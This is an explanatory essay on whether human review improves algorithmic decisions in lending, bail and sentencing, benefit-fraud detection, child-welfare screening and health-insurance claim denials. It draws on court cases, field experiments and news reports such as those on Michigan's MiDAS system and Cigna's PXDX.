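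### The reasons an applicant receives

Regulation B also requires a lender to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, or that they can ask for those reasons. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car, though listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

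For a scored refusal, one accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Take an applicant with 105 points at the hypothetical lender:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 38 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 22 | 24 |
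| Existing debts | 30 | 31 | 42 |
| Payment history | 40 | 34 | 37 |

The first method gives income as the main reason, with a shortfall of 18 points, followed by time in the current job, with a shortfall of 7. The second method also puts income first, but debts come second because their shortfall is 12 points, compared with 9 for time in the job. Both notices would be accurate in the sense the rule requires, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to change.

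When a person takes part in the decision, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal depend on where the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the score and a reviewer then refused the loan, they must come from what the reviewer considered. For a refusal in the referral band, which the CFPB calls a "gray band", they must come from both. The lender therefore needs a record of what each reviewer considered. A notice is false if the reviewer distrusted the applicant's business plan but picked "insufficient income" from a menu, or if it lists a reviewer's reasons for an application the reviewer opened for only four seconds.

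The CFPB has stopped explaining how the duty to give accurate reasons applies to newer models. In May 2025 it withdrew *Circular 2023-03* (2023), which dealt with lenders that use AI, along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB did not dispute the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The three changes to Regulation B that Cooley lists for July 2026 don't concern adverse action notices, so the duty still stands.

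European law entitles some applicants to a fuller explanation. The leading case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the assessment worked, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court noticed that this score could not be the one that had led to the refusal.

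That court's expert thought she should receive the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the calculation. The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. A national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the score it disclosed differed from the one it had used.

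Such a statement would have helped the applicant with the weekend job. If the lender had told her that another €450 of monthly income would have brought her to 120 points, she could have seen that her second job was enough and sent in the payslips. A US notice that lists only "income" would satisfy Regulation B, which does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. But the US duty covers refusals by people as well as by software, whereas the right in the Austrian case concerns automated decisions, including a credit bureau's score that the lender relies on heavily, and the applicant has to ask for the explanation.

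Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against disclosure in each case. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

### Two experiments with different results

Accurate reasons help an applicant to contest a decision, but they don't show whether reviewers improve decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate borrowing, they received 100 units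 of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender.

The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Leaving these out lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model and a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

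The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed their preference for women but not for Germans. The generic model favoured men and Germans, and it led to choices that disadvantaged women and Italians despite the warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms because the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart. Most would have earned more by always following the model. So they ignored much of the model's advice, but their decisions still reflected some of its bias. Their own preferences affected their choices about as strongly with a model as without one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked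 for guidance on when to override the model and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

An older experiment found more value in human judgment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. A credit platform gave the suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half also had a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half continued to see the recommendation without a slider.

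The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They tended to make many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, their payment defaults fell by 13% more than the other group's. A default meant only that a bill was overdue, so the result doesn't show how much money they saved in the long run.

Nearly all of the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, for which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, payment got worse. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers were accepting more risk to win sales, and orders grew more in the group with the slider. They had not registered their choice of subgroups in advance, although they ran a separate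 statistical search for the most important subgroups to guard against cherry-picking. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

The results most plausibly differ because the reviewers knew different things. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately showed the professionals the same facts the model had used. The professionals couldn't ring an employer or read a bank statement, so they had little to add except their own preferences. The suppliers, however, had visited customers, negotiated with them and seen their orders. The experiments also measured different outcomes, discrimination in one and late payment in the other, and a supplier could use private knowledge to improve repayment while still favouring people like themselves.

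Later research on a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, fits this explanation. People alone made the lender's loan decisions until 2020, and a model alone made them from 2021. Since mid-2023, loan officers who see the model's recommendation have made them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, facts that don't fit easily into a database. *AI-assisted Lending* (2026), a discussion of the study, gives examples from the officers' written comments, including family support and the explanation for a lawsuit. The officers added less profit where their incentives conflicted with the lender's.

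Human judgment can also make lending worse. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. The human underwriters did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which weakens the case for sending difficult applications to people. However, the experiment compared a model with human underwriting, whereas the suppliers and the Chinese loan officers started from a model's recommendation and adjusted it.

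For the hypothetical lender, this evidence favours choosing cases for review partly by what a reviewer could find out. An applicant with 119 points and a complete, consistent file may gain little from a 20-minute review. Someone with 90 points and no recorded income might gain a lot, but under the current rule, software refuses that person. Reviewers also have to be willing to use what they find. In another field experiment, loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when researchers encouraged them to question the model's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

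### When the action has to come first

A loan applicant can usually wait a day for a reviewer. But when a bank suspects that a thief is emptying a customer's account, the money may be gone in minutes, so software has to freeze the payment before a person reviews the decision.

Suppose software stops a €2,000 transfer. If the transfer was fraudulent, stopping it immediately saved the customer €2,000. If it was the customer's rent, an hour's delay probably does little harm, but a week's delay could put the tenancy at risk. Because the harm from a wrong freeze grows with time, the bank needs a deadline for reviewing each one and staff on duty at weekends. Even a reviewer who is always right would be a poor safeguard if each review took five days. The most useful check is often to contact the customer, who knows whether the payment is genuine, through a number the bank already holds.

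A bank could also limit what the software may do on its own. It might let the software hold a single payment but require a person to decide whether to close the account, because closure can wait.

### Accountability for the whole process

Some financial supervisors doubt that involving a person in each decision is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put more weight on firms keeping overall accountability. They were discussing generative AI, which can produce far more output than staff could check, so their view doesn't necessarily apply to credit scores. Firms had raised similar concerns with the Bank earlier in the year, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking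 down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

The supervisors' argument is a good one when the fault lies in the model as a whole. Upstart's overreaction in 2025, for example, showed up only in the totals. An executive responsible for the overall results has those figures and the power to change the model or its cut-off. Bank model-risk guidance also addresses the model as a whole.

But holding an executive accountable for overall results doesn't correct an individual refusal. If the hypothetical lender's executive reports that the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the board accepts that rate, 500 people still have the wrong decision. The woman in the Austrian case needed somebody to find out why she had been refused despite her good score, and an executive with satisfactory averages would have had no reason to look.

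The lender needs the executive because its reviewers have time for 100 complaints a month. If 300 people complain, only someone with authority over the budget can hire more reviewers or narrow the referral band to free up time for the current ones.

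## What does effective review involve in court and public-benefit decisions?

A judge who reviews a risk score has to consider the defendant's own circumstances as well as predict correctly. The judge also has to respect the defendant's right to answer the evidence and hear the reasons for the decision. An official deciding whether someone committed benefit fraud has similar duties. A careful hearing can still end in a worse prediction than the software's, so a court or agency has to check the accuracy of its predictions separately from its procedure.

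### How a score reaches a judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US. Before each hearing, the pretrial services agency gives the judge a report that scores the defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again. As with the Public Safety Assessment described earlier, a table turns the scores into a recommendation. For about 84% of defendants, the recommendation is release, either without conditions or with regular check-ins.

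The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial officer can recommend departing from the algorithm if a supervisor agrees. Officers do this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to suggest detention. The judge can then release the defendant, add conditions, set bail or order detention. The law there allows the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before the case ends.

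Risk scores help only a little in predicting whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports results for six pretrial tools. When comparing a defendant who would go on to miss court or reoffend with one who would not, the tools ranked the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

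A sentencing judge has to weigh more than the risk of reoffending, because a sentence also serves to punish, deter and rehabilitate. A prediction about reoffending can't determine how much punishment someone deserves.

### The conditions in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known US ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from one to ten on three scales, and Loomis scored high on all three.

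The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

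Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his history that the report listed, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. It upheld his sentence but limited what Wisconsin judges may do with COMPAS. They may consider a score when:

- diverting a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative;
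- assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision;
- setting the terms of probation or supervision.

In Wisconsin, a judge may not use a COMPAS risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that includes a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The report must also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

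These limits are hard to observe in practice, because a judge who concludes that an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community has largely decided on prison. A score that informs the first decision therefore also influences the second. In Loomis's case, the trial judge cited the score when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court accepted this partly because he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody can test that claim, not even the judge, because he had seen the score before deciding.

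The duty to give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can check whether the offence and the defendant's record support the sentence. This duty resembles California's corroboration rule for employers.

### What the defendant is owed

The Wisconsin court accepted that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. It cited *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The US Supreme Court found this unlawful because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the information.

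A statistical check cannot replace a person's chance to point out errors in their own case. Suppose a report lists 12 previous arrests, four of which belong to the defendant's brother. The defendant could point out the mistake in a minute, but a validation study of 10,000 people would not reveal it, and might correctly show that the tool works well on average.

The judge also has to look beyond the group to the individual. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even with no violent offence on record. The score may fairly summarise how such people behave on average, but it does not show why this person failed under supervision or whether the cause still exists. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of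 cases.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to oversee algorithms well, when most research suggests people can't. The policies may therefore make a faulty tool look acceptable while shifting the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. Green still accepts that ethical and contextual decisions need human judgment. Green would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

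Green's objection is strongest where governments present human review as a way to catch errors. A hearing has other purposes, and a defendant would be entitled to one even if judges predicted no better than the software. It is difficult to measure whether judges predict better.

### The outcomes nobody observes

If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, court records show which of the 80 missed a hearing or were arrested again, but not what the other 20 would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, but they can approve a few doubtful applicants at random to see whether they repay. A court can hardly do the same with defendants it thinks are dangerous.

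If released, the 20 might not have behaved like other released defendants with the same score. The judge may have detained one of them because of a threat to a witness, which the score does not reflect.

The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on what researchers assume detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues calculated this share first by assuming that none of them would have missed court or reoffended, and then by assuming that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share could be anything from 0% to 98%.

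### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who released different shares of defendants. The city assigned cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending that trend suggests a misconduct rate of about 12% if judges released everyone in the group. Repeating this at different score cut-offs gives an estimate of how defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

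The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise look skilled merely for releasing fewer people. Under this comparison, a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does scores the same as the algorithm, regardless of how many defendants the judge prefers to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. In a court that releases 800 of every 1,000 defendants, about 19 more people would miss a hearing or face a new arrest. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

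The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

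This finding is more hopeful than the average suggests, but it rests on roughly six successful judges, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62. These judges had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would struggle to identify them without measuring their results.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether seeing a score helps judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first hearings. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. They then chose between release on a signed promise to return and cash bail, which some defendants could pay. The researchers also knew the tool's recommendation when the judge did not see it.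 The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in their 2024 preprint.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

The judges agreed with the recommendation slightly more often when they saw it, but their decisions were no more accurate. Random assignment let the researchers establish this without knowing how everyone given cash bail would have behaved if released unconditionally.

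Suppose 100 people come to court, and 30 of them would reoffend if released on a promise. The judge releases 75, of whom 20 reoffend, and sets cash bail for 25. Those 20 releases were errors. Only 10 of the 25 people given cash bail would have reoffended, so the other 15 decisions were errors too, which makes 35. The same total comes from a formula:

errors = cash bail decisions − people who would reoffend if released + 2 × released people who reoffend

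In the example, that is 25 − 30 + 40 = 35. Nobody can observe the 30, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that always following the tool would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding instead also did worse than the judges. That analysis dates from 2024 at the latest, so it may not hold for current models.

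This seems to conflict with the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges, but the two studies differed in place, tool and comparison. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. The Dane County analysis used the tool's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judges' decisions. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. A county with that problem could change the table that converts scores into recommendations without changing the scores.

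That table can influence judges in its own right. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' bail decisions in Kentucky changed when the state added recommendations to its risk scores, even where the predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright explains that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who reoffends if the tool recommended release.

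Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges went back to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also systematically departed from its recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the study, they reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones,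 and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Some of these departures were probably not mistakes. Simulations by Stevenson and Doleac (2019) suggest that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the largest change would have been relatively more prison for defendants under 23. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending counts youth against them, while a judge may see it as a reason for mercy. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city can't make that allowance, so researchers can score bail decisions as right or wrong more easily than sentences.

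Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from a recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges' departures in Virginia were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which may reflect bias. Yet the 2019 simulations suggest that strict compliance with the recommendations might have slightly widened racial disparities, so removing judges' discretion would not have solved the problem.

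A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen shows how people can add a disparity of their own when they use a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, though less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants it affected the two groups differently. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, so the experiment can't show how large this effect is in court. It suggests, though, that courts should check final decisions for disparities as well as the scores.

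### Michigan's false fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could determine that they had committed fraud without anyone reviewing the case, so a claimant who never saw the questionnaire could be found to have committed fraud without a chance to respond.

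The state later reviewed the fraud findings. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those, about 9,900, were also wrong.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because the cases were not randomly assigned and "some involvement" could mean anything from phoning the claimant to clicking on a screen.

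The staff could have caught most of the errors and still left an error rate that high. Suppose they received 100 suspected frauds, of which 85 were false, the same proportion as in the automated findings. If they confirmed all 15 real frauds and rejected 73 of the 85 false ones, 12 of the 27 remaining findings would be wrong, or 44%. When a system is wrong this often, catching most of its errors isn't enough, and the agency needs to repair it or stop using it.

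### What an official must find out

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an official who signs a recommendation without asking how often the system is wrong may be acting unlawfully under English public law. The argument starts from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the start of the school year. Teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools.

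The education secretary lost. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that when an AI system's recommendation materially influences an official's decision, the same duty covers the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The duty would matter most for decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved, since the UK's statutory safeguards for automated decisions don't apply to those decisions.

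Suppose a benefits officer receives a fraud warning from a system whose supplier calls it 95% accurate. The agency has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 900 of these, but it also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. Its overall accuracy is 95%, yet about 85% of its warnings are false. An officer who knows only the accuracy figure could easily treat a warning as near-proof of fraud, but knowing how many warnings are false would lead the officer to see it as a reason to contact the claimant.

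An officer can't work this out from a single file, so the agency would have to find out and tell its staff. The written warnings in *Loomis* do something similar for judges, although they describe the tool's weaknesses without giving an error rate.

The duty has limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court said that what to investigate is mainly up to the public authority, and that a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is strict enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about how reliable that system is.

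*The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought. Neither that case nor *Tameside* concerned an AI recommendation, so a court could still accept or reject Huq's extension of the duty.

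## What does effective review involve when the decision is an ethical one?

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who could receive it. One will probably die within weeks without a transplant. The other can wait for months, but would probably live ten years longer with the liver than the first patient would. Doctors can check some of these estimates against what happens later, but the outcomes won't show whether urgency should have counted for more than extra years of life.

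The hospital's staff could disagree even if they knew every fact, whereas a court deciding bail doesn't know what a detained defendant would have done if released. Officials deciding whether to investigate a family face a conflict similar to the hospital's, because an investigation can protect a child in danger but also frighten a child who was safe. Health insurers face one when they decide which treatments are worth paying for.

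Most of these decisions also include questions that have right answers. If the hospital has recorded the wrong blood group, a reviewer who notices has corrected a factual error. The reviewer's work on the other questions is harder to judge.

### Judging a review without a right answer

An agency can measure how consistent its screeners are. Suppose two screeners separately read the same 100 reports about children, and each decides to investigate 50 families. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50 reports. If they actually agree on 80, that is 30 more than chance out of a possible 50, which gives a score of 0.6 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. A score near zero would mean that a family's treatment depended on which screener read the report. But a high score doesn't show that the decisions are good, since two screeners who share a prejudice will also agree.

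An agency can also read the reasons a reviewer gives and check whether the facts cited are in the file, whether they bear on the decision, and whether the office accepts the same reason in other cases. It can ask whether the person affected had a chance to respond before the decision took effect.

The most revealing test may be for the agency to take an old file, change a fact that ought to matter, such as the child's age, and give it to reviewers who haven't seen the original. If age never affects their decisions, they probably aren't considering it. Changing the family's race should make no difference. Deciding which facts ought to matter is itself an ethical judgment, but the agency can publish that judgment and let people dispute it.

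### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

When somebody reports that a child may be at risk in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, screeners saw a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the county's records about the family. The county's work on the tool included an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), but use of the tool remained contentious.

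The early version of the tool estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that someone would report the child again in that time if it didn't. Neither estimate measures whether the child is in immediate danger. The screener hears the allegation, which the score leaves out, and can ask a teacher how the child seemed that morning. A screener may also know that a long record sometimes reflects close official attention more than bad parenting. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the criticism that agencies over-surveil some families and that tools like Allegheny's then build this into their scores.

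Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors found in 2022 that the screeners' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's would have been. The county then sent them corrected data, and they reran the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of reported children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated under two hypothetical rules. The last row comes from the paper's counts of children in the tool's top risk category.

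| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Rule: investigate every child rated high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Rule: investigate only the top category | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding compares the second row with the third. It partly reflects the cutoff the researchers chose, since the rule in the third row would have led to investigations of far more families than the screeners' decisions did. The gap is smaller under the stricter rule but still larger than the screeners' gap, so the finding holds.

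The table doesn't show that the tool made screening fairer, because the gap was almost the same before the tool was in use. Stapleton and colleagues also warn that other things may have changed over the period. Nor can the investigation rates show whether a smaller gap would be fairer. If callers report Black families on thinner evidence, a gap of 7.1 points may be too large. But if more of the reported Black children really need protection, closing the gap could leave some of them unprotected.

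The accuracy comparison was much less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and the screeners 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

They also doubt that accuracy is the right measure. An investigation can itself lead to a foster placement, so acting on a prediction can help it come true. The screeners also weren't trying to predict the same things as the tool. A screener who keeps a child out of care by sending help to a struggling family could appear to have made a mistake by this measure.

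*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that using a score can also reduce bias in people's decisions. When workers could see the score, racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children fell. The suggested explanation is that workers began comparing a Black child who had a low score with other low-scoring children, rather than relying on a stereotype, as they might have before. These workers were already eager to treat families more equally, so the effect may be weaker in other agencies.

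### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The insurer's system, PXDX, checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system marked the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signed off on it in a batch. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took ten seconds.

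Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If the doctors had spent 4.2 minutes on each, as the hypothetical lender's reviewers can, the work would have taken 21,000 hours, or 75 full-time reviewers for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each refusal by hand would be an administrative hassle and require hiring many more doctors. He also said the system stopped payment for unneeded and sometimes harmful care.

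Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they withheld payment rather than care.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a deficiency, which the test confirmed. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. A patient would normally need a test to have a deficiency on record, so anyone who read this reason could see that it was flawed. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

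The independent reviewer noted that the test had confirmed the deficiency. That result alone can't justify ordering the test, because a doctor can be right to order a test that comes back normal. The justification depends on whether the patient's symptoms were a good enough reason at the time, and a reviewer has to open the file to find out.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. If 30,000 of the 300,000 refusals were unjustified and patients appealed them at that rate, 1,500 would be reconsidered and patients would be left with the bills for the other 28,500.

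Patients sued Cigna over PXDX in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue. Another suit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns UnitedHealth's use of the nH Predict algorithm. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reported in September that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to hand over internal information (Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

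### Putting a clinician in charge of refusals

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software refuse treatment on medical grounds. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Signing 50 refusals in ten seconds would not meet this standard, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to look for other evidence that the clinician considered the patient. The law's reach is also limited, because many US employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves, and federal law largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

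The federal government has taken a similar approach in WISeR, a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. It covers selected treatments under traditional Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled people. Technology companies use AI to help check whether a treatment meets Medicare's rules, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse it. Cigna said its refusals affected only payment, but WISeR's check can come before treatment, so a wrong refusal could leave a patient in pain while the doctor appeals.

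The companies also earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician works for a business that makes more money from a refusal than from an approval. That is a good reason for Medicare to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample, including refusals that nobody appealed, though it doesn't prove that any particular refusal is wrong.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

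Rules like these assume that a clinician's involvement gives people control over the decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for such control. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely.

One condition, *tracking*, requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have acted differently. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs got the right answers only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

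The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

PXDX looks a lot like the wolf detector by the first of these standards. It responded to a diagnosis code, which often goes along with medical need, and the doctor who signed the refusal didn't look for anything else. The result would have been the same even if Van Terheyden's file had contained much stronger evidence.

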